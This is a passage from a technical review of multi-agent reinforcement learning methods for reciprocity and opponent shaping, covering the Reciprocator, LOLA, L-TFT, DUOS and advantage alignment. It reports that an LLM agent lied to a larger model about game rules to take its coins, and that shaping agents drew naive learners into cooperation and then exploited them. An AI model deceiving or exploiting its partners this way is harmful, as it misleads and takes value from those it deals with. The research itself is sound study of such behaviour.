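The detector in Fruit Gathering learned to distinguish two particular policies, and it places every other partner somewhere between them. Wang and colleagues argue that it will also grade unfamiliar partners correctly because it has learned to look at how often a partner fires, but they report no separate test of this. A partner that found a way to do harm without firing would probably be rated as cooperative. The Bayesian Reciprocator has a similar limit because it considers only the types of player on its initial list, though in the simulations that list included every type it could meet.

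Much of the recent work on unfamiliar partners comes from zero-shot coordination, the study of agents that must cooperate with new partners without further training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) attributes the difficulty of doing this to the training data. Agents that train together adapt to one another, so they see only the situations that their shared habits produce, and a new partner leads them into situations they haven't seen.

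The usual remedy is to train with a more varied set of partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found that this often does not work reliably with unseen partners. They blocked off some of the game's states during training, which exposed the agent to a wide range of partners that play badly, and reported better coordination with new partners, including people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the environment as well, training its agent with partners from many generated environments. When paired with new partners in new environments, the agent did better than the other methods tested, both in a foraging task and in Overcooked, a cooking game.

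People are a harder test because no designer trained them. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a study with 119 participants, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. An agent that uses learned representations of strategies to adapt to its partner achieved higher team scores than both rival agents, and participants trusted it more than one of those rivals.

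Partners in these games share a goal, so they have nothing to gain by misleading the agent. In a social dilemma, a defector benefits from looking cooperative, and it can learn which signs the detector relies on. Good results in Overcooked are therefore only weak evidence that an agent will recognise an unfamiliar defector.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Like Morri and colleagues' agent, its agent predicts its partner's actions and does not score how cooperative the partner is. The predictor first trains on 200,000 games of 100 rounds each between randomly generated players. During play, the agent uses the predictor to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the moves that lead to more reward. Random players cover a wide range of behaviour in a game with two moves, but in a game like Coins, most random policies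 would wander around the board. Training on them would teach an agent little about a competent partner that steals one coin in ten.

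## Training agents to match a partner's conduct

amTFT and the agent from Wang and colleagues both rely on a cooperative policy and a defecting policy learned before play. In 2019, Eccles and colleagues argued that agents should instead learn to reciprocate while they learn the game, without a simulator, because it is often unclear what full cooperation or full defection would be. Their agents train together from the start, and some of them earn extra reward for matching how considerate another agent has been.

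### Innovators and imitators

Each game includes an innovator, which learns only from the game's reward, and imitators, which also earn an intrinsic reward, added by the designer, for matching the innovator's conduct. If the innovator takes an imitator's coins, the imitator takes the innovator's coins in return, and the innovator ends up with less. The innovator can then learn by trial and error to leave the imitator's coins alone.

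Rewarding every agent for the group's total would be simpler, but a selfish learner could exploit such a group, and an idle agent would still get credit for what the others did. Agents would also need access to one another's rewards, which they often don't have.

Eccles and colleagues turned Axelrod's four properties into requirements for training. An imitator should not behave badly early in training, or the innovator may never discover that cooperation pays. It should respond to the innovator within the same game, because an imitator that adopted the innovator's habits only gradually over many games would give no feedback on any particular act. It should also respond to harmful behaviour, and its memory of that behaviour should fade.

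### Measuring niceness

The learned version of the imitator scores each of the innovator's actions by its effect on the imitator:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward the imitator can expect when the innovator is in state s, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect once the innovator has also taken action a. A neural network learns both functions from the innovator's states and actions and the imitator's own rewards. The imitator therefore needs to observe the innovator's states and actions, but not the innovator's rewards.

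An agent's niceness N over the game so far is a sum in which older actions count for less:

N = n(now) + γ × n(one step ago) + γ² × n(two steps ago) + …

The imitator computes N for the innovator, then for itself as if it were in the innovator's place. Its intrinsic reward is

−(N of the imitator − N of the innovator)²

Suppose that γ is 0.9, both totals are 0, and the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins, an act with a niceness of −0.35. The imitator's intrinsic reward falls to −0.12. Five steps later, the innovator's total has decayed to −0.21 and the intrinsic reward is −0.04. If the imitator now takes one of the innovator's coins, its own total becomes −0.35, the gap narrows, and the intrinsic reward rises to −0.02. But from the seventh step on, the innovator's total is closer to 0 than to −0.35, so retaliating would widen the gap. With a larger γ, the total decays more slowly,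 so retaliation raises the intrinsic reward for longer after a theft.

The imitator also loses intrinsic reward when it is nastier than the innovator, which matters in Coins because the imitator has its own incentive to steal.

The 2019 paper divides the intrinsic reward by its average over a batch of experience. That average is negative, so the formula as printed would reward the imitator for failing to match. An implementation should divide by the average absolute value of the intrinsic reward instead.

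V(s) averages over what the innovator usually does in state s, so niceness compares an action with the innovator's own habits. Suppose an innovator next to the imitator's coin takes it 80% of the time. Ignoring later effects, V already includes an expected loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, so taking the coin scores −2 + 1.6 = −0.4 and leaving it scores +1.6. The innovator's niceness averages 0, and an imitator that steals just as readily also averages 0, so the two still match. Unlike amTFT, niceness has no fixed standard of good conduct.

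### Symmetric games and rare actions

The network learns from the innovator's position, and the imitator then uses it to judge itself. This works only if both players have the same possible states and actions, see the same thing in the same state, and have the same payoffs. In Coins the players own different colours, so Eccles and colleagues swapped the colours in the innovator's view. The method does not apply to a game between a buyer and a seller, for example, because their actions differ.

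The two players' payoffs may not have to match exactly. Morri and colleagues, whose agent also puts itself in its partner's place, gave one player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the other 9, 7, −2 and −4. Two copies of their cooperative agent still reached the highest combined reward. However, both players ranked the four outcomes in the same order, and a game with two moves is an easy test.

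The other weakness is that the network has little data on actions the innovator rarely takes. If the innovator never steals coins, the network has no examples of the harm a theft does, and it may score the imitator's thefts as harmless. Eccles and colleagues therefore had the imitator estimate the innovator's policy and added a penalty for departing from it. The penalty is a constant times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is largest for actions the innovator would almost never choose. They found that matching niceness often worked without this correction, probably because some actions hurt others no matter who takes them.

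A second version of the imitator has no network. It matches a hand-coded score, which the designer writes separately for each game:

| Game | What the hand-coded score counts |
| --- | --- |
| Coins | −1 for each of the other player's coins taken |
| Cleanup | +1 for each action that removes waste |
| Harvest | For each apple eaten, the number of apples within two squares of it, up to 3 |

This version shows what reciprocity can achieve when the agent already knows which acts are cooperative. Comparing it with the learned version shows how much the agent loses by having to learn this.

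### Results in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

In Coins, one innovator played one imitator for 500 steps. With either kind of imitator, the pair earned more than two selfish agents and left more coins to their owners. Neither kind came close to the near-perfect cooperation of amTFT. In *The Imitation Game*, a shorter account of the work, Eccles and colleagues suggest that the imitators' responses were less clear than amTFT's. A thief gains 1 point and loses 2 if the imitator steals back, so stealing becomes unprofitable if the imitator steals back after just over half of all thefts. But the innovator also has to work out which of its actions caused the loss.

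The other two games had one innovator and four imitators. Copying gives an innovator in a group much more influence than it would otherwise have. Suppose an agent gives up 3 apples to make a cleaning trip in Cleanup, and the trip adds 1 apple to the harvest of each of the five agents. An innovator that cleans alone loses 2 apples overall. If all four imitators then make the same trip, the innovator gains 5 apples in total after giving up 3, so it ends up 2 ahead.

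Groups with either kind of imitator earned far more reward in Cleanup than groups of five selfish agents, and the learned imitators did nearly as well as the hand-coded ones. In a typical game, the innovator went to clean the river from time to time and several imitators joined it. All five agents shared the cleaning fairly equally.

In Harvest, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat, and apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. If agents eat every apple in a patch, the patch never recovers. Each agent does best by eating quickly, but if they all do, the food runs out early in the game. Eccles and colleagues measured the average fraction of the 1,000-step game that had passed when agents picked their apples. A harvest spread evenly over the game scores 0.5, and selfish agents scored 0.1.

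Groups with imitators also ran down the apples at first, as they became better at collecting them. Later in training, their harvests became more sustainable and their total reward rose. Groups with the hand-coded version recovered sooner and reached a higher reward than those with the learned version, which still came close to exhausting the apples in a typical game. Eccles and colleagues suggest that scarcity helps the network, because each agent's choices affect the others more when few apples are left.

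### Evidence that the imitators reciprocate

A group's reward could rise for reasons other than reciprocity, so Eccles and colleagues ran several further checks.

They trained another network to predict every agent's next action in Cleanup and measured how much its predictions for one agent relied on another. With hand-coded imitators, the innovator's influence on an imitator scored 0.97, compared with about 0.3 in the other direction and between imitators. With learned imitators, the innovator's influence scored 0.35, compared with about 0.2 for the other pairings. Selfish agents influenced one another at 0.27. The hand-coded imitators clearly followed the innovator, but the evidence for the learned ones is weaker because the innovator's influence on them was only slightly higher than the influence among selfish agents.

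The learned imitator was also tested in Cleanup with parts removed. Imitators with only the penalty for departing from the innovator's policy did no better than selfish agents, so copying that policy was not enough. Those with only the niceness reward solved the dilemma in some training runs but not others.

In another test, they took an innovator that had learned to clean while playing with four imitators, filled the game with copies of it, and let the copies keep learning. Cleaning and group reward both fell quickly. The innovator had cooperated because the imitators made cooperation rewarding, so the group needs reciprocators for as long as its selfish members keep learning.

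In Coins, the niceness network gave an average score over 100 games of −0.35 when an innovator took the imitator's coin, −0.004 when it took its own coin and 0.007 when it took no coin. The network also gave negative scores to steps towards the imitator's coins. The score for a theft is much smaller in size than the 2 points the imitator loses, as one would expect if the network had already predicted most thefts from the innovator's position.

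These experiments follow groups through training but do not test a fully trained imitator with an unfamiliar partner or against a constant defector, so they give little evidence of how imitators would score on the measures that Lerer and Peysakhovich used.

### Reciprocator: a reward for settling accounts

The Reciprocator, the agent in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, also learns from an intrinsic reward, but this reward is for repaying its partner. Its learned baselines, described earlier, measure each player's influence on the other's reward, and the agent keeps a balance of these influences:

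new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the partner

intrinsic reward = old balance × agent's influence on the partner

If the balance is 0 and the partner takes one of the agent's coins, an influence of −2, the balance falls to −2. If the agent then takes one of the partner's coins, also an influence of −2, it earns an intrinsic reward of (−2) × (−2) = 4. The balance returns to 0, so further retaliation would earn no intrinsic reward. If the agent instead did the partner a favour worth 1 while the balance was −2, its intrinsic reward would be −2. When the partner is kind first, the balance becomes positive, and the agent earns intrinsic reward by being kind in return.

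The imitator's record fades with time, while the Reciprocator's lasts until the agent has reciprocated. Unlike the imitator, the Reciprocator also has to see its partner's rewards to estimate its own influence on them.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 a round and mutual defection gives −2, two selfish learners averaged −1.98. When a Reciprocator was paired with a selfish learner, they averaged −1.03 and −1.06 respectively, close to full cooperation. In Coins, a selfish learner that trained with a Reciprocator came to prefer its own coins, and both earned positive rewards. Two Reciprocators quickly learned not to take each other's coins.

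Cooperation between a Reciprocator and a selfish learner rose and fell when the two played sampled games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the paper, a partner that always cooperates becomes predictable. Its actions then no longer differ from the baseline, which tracks its habits, and the balance falls to zero. The Reciprocator's own reward now dominates, and it begins to defect. The partner defects in response, the intrinsic reward grows again, and cooperation returns.

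### Making agents unsure whose side they are on

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, produced reciprocity without rewarding it. A learner that trains against a mixture of constant defectors and tit-for-tat players has to watch its partner and respond to what it does. Ordinary self-play provides no such mixture, because all the agents soon defect. Baker's method creates variety by changing what the agents want from one training game to the next:

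1. The training program divides the agents into random groups, some of which may contain only one agent.
2. In each group, an agent's reward becomes a weighted average of the members' rewards, with random weights.
3. Each agent sees the weights with random errors added. It knows how large its own errors tend to be, and this varies from agent to agent.
4. In testing, each agent receives only its own reward and knows this for certain.

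In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets −2. An agent that puts more than a third of its weight on its partner's reward does better in any single round by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Under the sampling rules, this is true of about three agents in eight. The agents therefore meet both real cooperators and selfish players in training, and cannot reliably tell them apart from what they see of the weights.

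Selfish agents in this game learned to always defect. Baker's agents learned to cooperate with one another and defected much more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. They cooperated only if they saw different errors in the weights, and always defected when both saw the same wrong weights. If their errors differed but had the same typical size, they cooperated but often kept cooperating with a constant defector. Letting agents sometimes play older versions of themselves also made reciprocity much more stable.

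In a three-agent version, two random players met in each round while the third watched. Baker's agents tended to defect against a constant defector they had only watched, and to cooperate with a constant cooperator. This behavior is an early form of reputation, but it was much less reliable when an agent had to tell a former partner from a defector.

Reciprocity can also leave an agent out. In a survival game called Oasis, three agents competed for food that could support only two. With enough uncertainty in training, two agents often teamed up against the third, which suffered up to 90% of the deaths. Training took many games, about 3.8 million for every 1,000 rounds of updates, and agents that trained in fixed teams still controlled the food better.

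Baker's agents also learned to cooperate in Cleanup and Harvest, but uncertainty about the reward-sharing weights made no difference in those games. Sharing random amounts of reward in training was enough, so these results are not evidence that the agents had learned to reciprocate.

### Comparisons in 2026

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, entered the Reciprocator in tournaments against agents designed to influence how their partners learn. One of the games was Chicken, in which each of two drivers can swerve or go straight, and both do worst if neither swerves. The scores are averages per round, or per step in Coins:

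| Game | Reciprocator's place | Its score | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7th of 9 | 1.64 | 2.18 |
| Chicken | 1st of 7 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Stag Hunt | 7th of 7 | 2.76 | 3.67 |
| Coins | 5th of 5 | −0.56 | 0.33 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, the Reciprocator averaged 1.08 against a selfish learner, which averaged 1.93. They cooperated far less than the agents in the 2024 experiments, where cooperation was nearly complete. The Reciprocator did better with copies of itself, ranking second among the five methods that played all four of these games.

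The tournament put the Reciprocator at a disadvantage because scores counted the whole learning period, and it started untrained while several rivals had trained beforehand. Each pairing in Coins lasted 16 episodes, but in the 2024 experiments the Reciprocator's effect on its partner appeared only after about 25, so Lee and colleagues mark the Coins result as doubtful. But in the other games, unlike many of its rivals, the Reciprocator saw its partner's exact policy and payoffs and played 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update.

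Lee and colleagues also found that the formula in the Reciprocator paper and its published code give different results. An agent they built from the formula failed to teach a selfish learner to cooperate in any of 8 runs, while the published code succeeded in all 8. The code is therefore the better starting point for anyone who wants to use the method.

Neither Lee et al. nor Morri et al. tested Eccles et al.'s imitators or Baker's agents. Both studies used only two-player games, and Lee et al. left Harvest and Cleanup, where the imitators had their most distinctive results, to future work.

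## Reciprocity towards a partner that is still learning

The innovators in Eccles and colleagues' experiments learned to clean the river because the imitators made cleaning worthwhile, and they soon stopped when they were grouped only with each other. How an agent treats a learning partner now affects how that partner will behave later. Opponent shaping methods exploit this by having the agent choose its actions partly for their effect on what the partner learns, though the "opponent" may well be a cooperator.

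The partner in this work is typically a naive learner, which trains only on its own reward, as agents do in selfish self-play, and updates its policy slightly after each batch of games. Two naive learners trained together usually end up defecting against each other.

### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with a method called LOLA. A naive learner maximises its reward against its partner's present policy. A LOLA agent maximises the reward it expects after its partner's next learning step, and it takes into account that its own policy affects what that step will be. Its update is

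change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the agent's and the partner's policies, V₁ and V₂ are their expected total rewards, δ is the agent's step size and η is the partner's. The parts work as follows:

- ∂V₁/∂θ₁ is how much the agent gains by changing its own policy while its partner stays the same. A naive learner uses only this term.
- ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much the agent gains if the partner's policy changes.
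- ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how much a change in the agent's policy alters the direction in which the partner learns.

A simplified game shows the effect. In Foerster and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player −1, mutual defection −2, a lone defector 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore costs a player 1 point and gives its partner 2. Suppose that the partner cooperates with probability *y* in every round. The agent cooperates with probability *r* after the partner cooperates and never after it defects, so it always defects if *r* is 0 and plays tit-for-tat if *r* is 1. Their average rewards per round are

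V₁ = −2 + 2*y* − *ry* and V₂ = −2 + 2*ry* − *y*.

Suppose the agent's reciprocation *r* and the partner's cooperation *y* are both 0.5. A naive learner uses only the first term of the update, −*y* = −0.5, so it reciprocates less and drifts towards constant defection. For a LOLA agent, ∂V₁/∂*y* is 2 − *r* = 1.5 and the mixed derivative is 2. With η at 0.4, the whole update is proportional to −0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.7, so the agent reciprocates more. Once *r* is above 0.5, the partner gains by cooperating and starts learning to do so.

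The agent does not reach full tit-for-tat. Once the partner always cooperates, the update falls to zero at *r* = 0.75, where the agent averages −0.75 and the partner −1.5. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the agent gets most of the gain.

LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner that takes one small step of a known size, and that the agent has access to the partner's rewards and parameters. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the last assumption by fitting a model to the partner's observed actions.

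"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) trained 50 pairs of agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with each agent remembering only the previous round. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, almost the score for constant defection, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. When they had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, the probability fell to 66% and the average reward to −1.17. In the game Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. When the agents used a fitted model of their partner, the figure was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected if they ignored colour.

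Foerster and colleagues also checked whether a partner could do better by thinking one step further ahead. Second-order LOLA assumes that its partner uses LOLA. These are the average rewards of the agent in the left-hand column:

| Agent | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

LOLA was the best choice against either partner, so these results showed no sign of an arms race. However, Foerster and colleagues tested only gradient-based learners, and they expected that a more thorough search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

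LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA can also move agents away from stable points.

### Learning tit-for-tat

In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Riché treated the choice of learning algorithm as a move in a game between parties whose agents keep learning after release. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither party would gain by releasing a different one. Clifton and Riché looked for an equilibrium that also maximises a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for the group. In their experiments, this was the sum of the two players' rewards.

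Their agent, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), does not try to steer its partner's next update as LOLA does. It cooperates while its partner seems to be learning to cooperate, and punishes when it does not. The test has to concern the partner's learning because a cooperative beginner plays almost at random, and many of its actions look like defections. L-TFT works as follows:

1. While playing, the agent learns a cooperative policy from the summed rewards and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward.
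2. It fits two models to the partner's recent actions. One assumes a cooperative learner that uses the same algorithm and explores at an unknown rate. The other is a flexible network that imitates whatever the partner does.
3. After each 20-step episode, it resamples the recent actions many times and counts how often the flexible model predicts them better. If the proportion is above a cutoff *q*, the agent concludes that its partner has defected. It averages the test over several episodes to make it steadier.
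4. It punishes for one episode and announces that it is doing so, and a partner that also uses L-TFT does not retaliate. This prevents the echoes that can trap two amTFT agents.

If the flexible model wins in 80% of the samples, an agent punishes when its *q* is 0.55 or 0.75, but not when it is 0.95. In Coins, Clifton and Riché also had to treat moves of nearly equal value as equal. Otherwise the agent could mistake a different route to the same coin for a defection, the problem that ruined Lerer and Peysakhovich's grim trigger agent.

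Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. L-TFT also reached cooperation with an exploiter that knew the cutoff, simulated the test and defected whenever it expected to escape detection. Against a naive selfish learner, L-TFT kept punishing and earned little.

Two designers may not know each other's cutoffs, so Clifton and Riché tried several combinations over 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows the results for two partners, an exploiter that assumes a cutoff of 0.95 and an L-TFT agent with that cutoff:

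| Agent's cutoff *q* | Agent, against the exploiter | Exploiter | Agent, against L-TFT | L-TFT partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | −0.91 | −1.81 | −0.98 | −1.38 |
| 0.75 | −1.21 | −1.35 | −1.09 | −1.13 |
| 0.95 | −1.41 | −0.98 | −1.11 | −1.11 |

A low cutoff punishes the exploiter severely but also considerably lowers an honest partner's payoff, while a high cutoff is fair to an honest partner but lets the exploiter escape punishment. In the equilibrium of this game between designers, the two sides earned −1.23 and −1.08, somewhat worse than the −1 of full cooperation. The losses came early, since every combination had settled into mutual cooperation by the last ten episodes.

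L-TFT requires access to its partner's rewards, and the two designers must agree on a welfare function in advance. The test also assumes a particular learning algorithm. If a cooperative partner learns in another way, the flexible model might fit its behavior better, and L-TFT would then punish it by mistake.

### Why shaping sometimes produces cooperation and sometimes extortion

In the simplified LOLA game, the agent settled on reciprocating three quarters of the time and kept most of the gains. Such a strategy is called extortion, after work by William Press and Freeman Dyson in 2012. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one of their strategies cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only its partner defects, 7/26 after only it defects, and 0 after mutual defection. Against a constant defector, both players end up with 1 point a round. Against a constant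 cooperator, the extorter averages 3.73 and the cooperator 1.91. The partner earns the most by cooperating fully, but the extorter's gain over mutual defection is always three times the partner's.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, worked out when shaping leads to extortion and when to cooperation. They began with repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which they could calculate rewards exactly:

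- An agent trained to shape naive learners learned to extort them, even if it started out always defecting.
- When two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, both became cooperative. Each rewarded the other for cooperating more, and both learned to do so.
- Agents that trained with a mixture of naive learners and other shapers learned to cooperate, and constant defection was no longer an equilibrium. Shapers that trained only with one another stayed in mutual defection.

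An agent can gain by shaping naive learners, which gives it a reason to leave mutual defection, while extortion is unprofitable against partners that also shape. Meulemans and colleagues used these two effects to explain LOLA, in which an agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's real policy. If the agent looks only a step or two ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the real LOLA partner, so both effects apply. With 20 steps, the simulated learner has moved far from the real partner. Agents trained this way tried to extort each other, and both did badly.

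They then built a version for neural networks that does not need the partner's parameters, rewards or learning rule. The agent sees a long series of consecutive games, so it can see its partner change, and it trains to maximise its reward over the whole series. A naive learner usually updates after a batch of parallel games, which makes the agent's influence hard to measure. One action in one game barely changes the partner's next update, but the updated partner then plays differently in every game of the batch. The training rule therefore credits each action with the later rewards from all the games. M-FOS, an earlier shaping method, gives too much weight to the current game, and agents trained with it in the same way ended up defecting.

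In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaping agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, without being told which kind of partner they had. They first coaxed a naive learner into cooperating, then exploited it towards the end of the series. In CleanUp-lite, naive partners cleaned more than the shaping agents did and zapped them less. Even so, the naive partners earned more than they did with agents trained by rival methods.

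A naive learner need not change its network's weights between games to be open to shaping. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* adapt within a single game by reading the history of play. They trained half the time against random strategies and half against another learning agent, without knowing which they faced, and learned to cooperate. Three further experiments traced how this happened:

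1. An agent trained only against random strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and play the best response.
2. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that agent learned to extort it.
3. When two of these extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative, first within games and then over the course of training.

Cooperation collapsed when the agents trained only with other learners, or when they were told at the start who their partner was. An agent that already knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, so there is no adaptation for the partner to influence. Each of these experiments used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and was run ten times.

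### Advantage alignment

LOLA's second derivatives are noisy to estimate, and the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced them with a product of quantities that agents often calculate anyway. An action's advantage is how much more total reward it brings than the agent would normally expect in that state, the same Q − V that Eccles and colleagues used to measure niceness. The agent learns as if the advantage of its action were

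A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of its own earlier advantages) × A₂

A₁ is the agent's own advantage, A₂ is the partner's, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum is positive if the game has recently gone better than the agent expected and negative if it has gone worse.

Suppose an action loses the agent 0.5 and gives the partner 1, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum is 2, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent learns to help the partner. If the sum is −2, the total is −1.5, so the agent learns not to help. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA and a later method, LOQA, contain a similar product. Their derivation assumes that the partner maximises its own reward and chooses an action more often the higher its value to the partner.

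In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with advantage alignment played something close to tit-for-tat. In Coins, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with constant cooperators, and constant defectors could not exploit them. But Lee and colleagues left advantage alignment out of their 2026 tournament because their reproduction of it failed their checks.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. They first trained several families of language models with ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent on its own reward. All became greedy, even those that had started out fairly cooperative.

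Their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, has two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The one with the winning hand values a coin at 10 and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then each claims some number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. The pair does best if both are honest and the player who values the coins more takes them all. The average rewards per round were:

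| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage alignment | Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage alignment | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

On Lerer and Peysakhovich's measures, advantage alignment has a SelfMatch of 41.6, a Safety of −1.3 and an IncentC of 7.1, compared with a Safety of −10 and an IncentC of −0.7 for the unconditional cooperator. The trained agents also take some advantage of a partner that always cooperates (fifth row).

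The more severe test was to train a new agent specifically to beat a fixed one. The new agent learned to cooperate when trained against a fixed advantage alignment agent, but learned to cheat when trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning effort. It sometimes told the larger model that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the larger model accepted this.

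Training was less reliable, and two of the eight runs ended in greedy behaviour. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output. Each agent also needs the other's advantages during training, but not afterwards.

### Agents that leave their partners worse off

Shaping can teach a partner to cooperate, but it can also teach it to accept exploitation. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games in a row and trained on its total reward over all of them. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

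Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator got 0. Two naive learners playing each other ended up with 1 point each per round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 points and the naive learner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, reduced its cooperation to a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. The result was almost the same whether the naive learner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving a naive learner a running count of outcomes within each game did not turn it into a shaper.

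The shaper's average of 3.96 points a round goes beyond extortion of the kind Press and Dyson described, which leaves the partner better off than mutual defection. With these payoffs, an agent can average more than 3.67 only if its partner averages less than 1. The naive learner could have secured 1 point a round by always defecting, so the shaper's score depended on the learner failing to learn to protect itself.

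DUOS, Lee and colleagues' 2026 agent, behaved similarly and won the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which the Reciprocator came seventh. DUOS is a learned update rule: after each match, a small network takes the agent's own experience and payoffs as input and computes a change to the agent's policy. Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise reward over a lifetime of 100 matches. Its partners were copies of itself (40%), naive learners (40%), agents that almost always cooperated (10%) and agents that almost always defected (10%). The researchers then repeatedly trained exploiters against the rule and added them to this mixture. In use, the rule's only information about its partner is the partner's moves.

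By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, those rates give DUOS about 4.4 points a round and the naive learner about 0.6. When Lee and colleagues replayed these lifetimes with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The changes in DUOS's policy over time therefore drew out the cooperation.

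| Shaping agent | Mutual defection pays each | Shaping agent earned | Naive learner earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOLA | −2 | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper | 1 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| DUOS | 1 | about 4.4 | about 0.6 |

The naive learner did better for having played with LOLA and worse for having played with the other two. One difference is that LOLA considers one learning step by its partner, while the other two were trained on their total reward over many such steps.

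The same method can also help both players if the shaper's reward favours cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the pair then cooperated almost all the time. In Stag Hunt, where the shaper had no reason to exploit its partner, each player's average reward rose from 1.30 to 3.96. A designer who wants a cooperative agent therefore has to make sure that its training does not reward exploitation.

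Partners that can shape or punish are much harder to exploit. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and in almost all rounds by the end. Copies from different training runs behaved similarly. Lee and colleagues also entered a reconstruction of Meulemans and colleagues' method, trained only to shape naive learners. It came last of nine in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated little with copies of itself, as Meulemans and colleagues' account would predict.

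The clearest cases of extortion come from games with two moves. In Coins, DUOS had to use a simpler rule that could only shrink or reverse its ordinary learning steps. It learned to leave them almost unchanged, so it behaved like a naive learner and finished third of five. M-FOS and SHAPER, two other shaping methods, both earned more than DUOS when they played against it.

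## Hand-built or learned reciprocity: the comparisons so far

Researchers disagree about whether to build reciprocity in by hand, as in amTFT, or let agents learn it, as Eccles and colleagues' imitators do. A hand-built switch makes the agent's response to defection abrupt and easy to recognise, so a partner soon learns that defecting lowers its own reward. Learned reciprocity requires less prior knowledge of the game and lets the agent respond mildly to a partner that defects only a little.

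### What each method requires

Every agent here has to practise the game, so the simulator column covers only the extra games a method needs to judge its partner. The last column gives the number of players in the published experiments.

| Method | Simulator | Partner's rewards | Partner's actions | Policies trained beforehand | Symmetric game | Players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
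| amTFT | During play, unless a learned Q-function is accurate enough | In training and play | Yes | Cooperative and defecting | No | 2 |
| CCC | Before play, to set thresholds | In training only | No | Cooperative and defecting | No | 2 |
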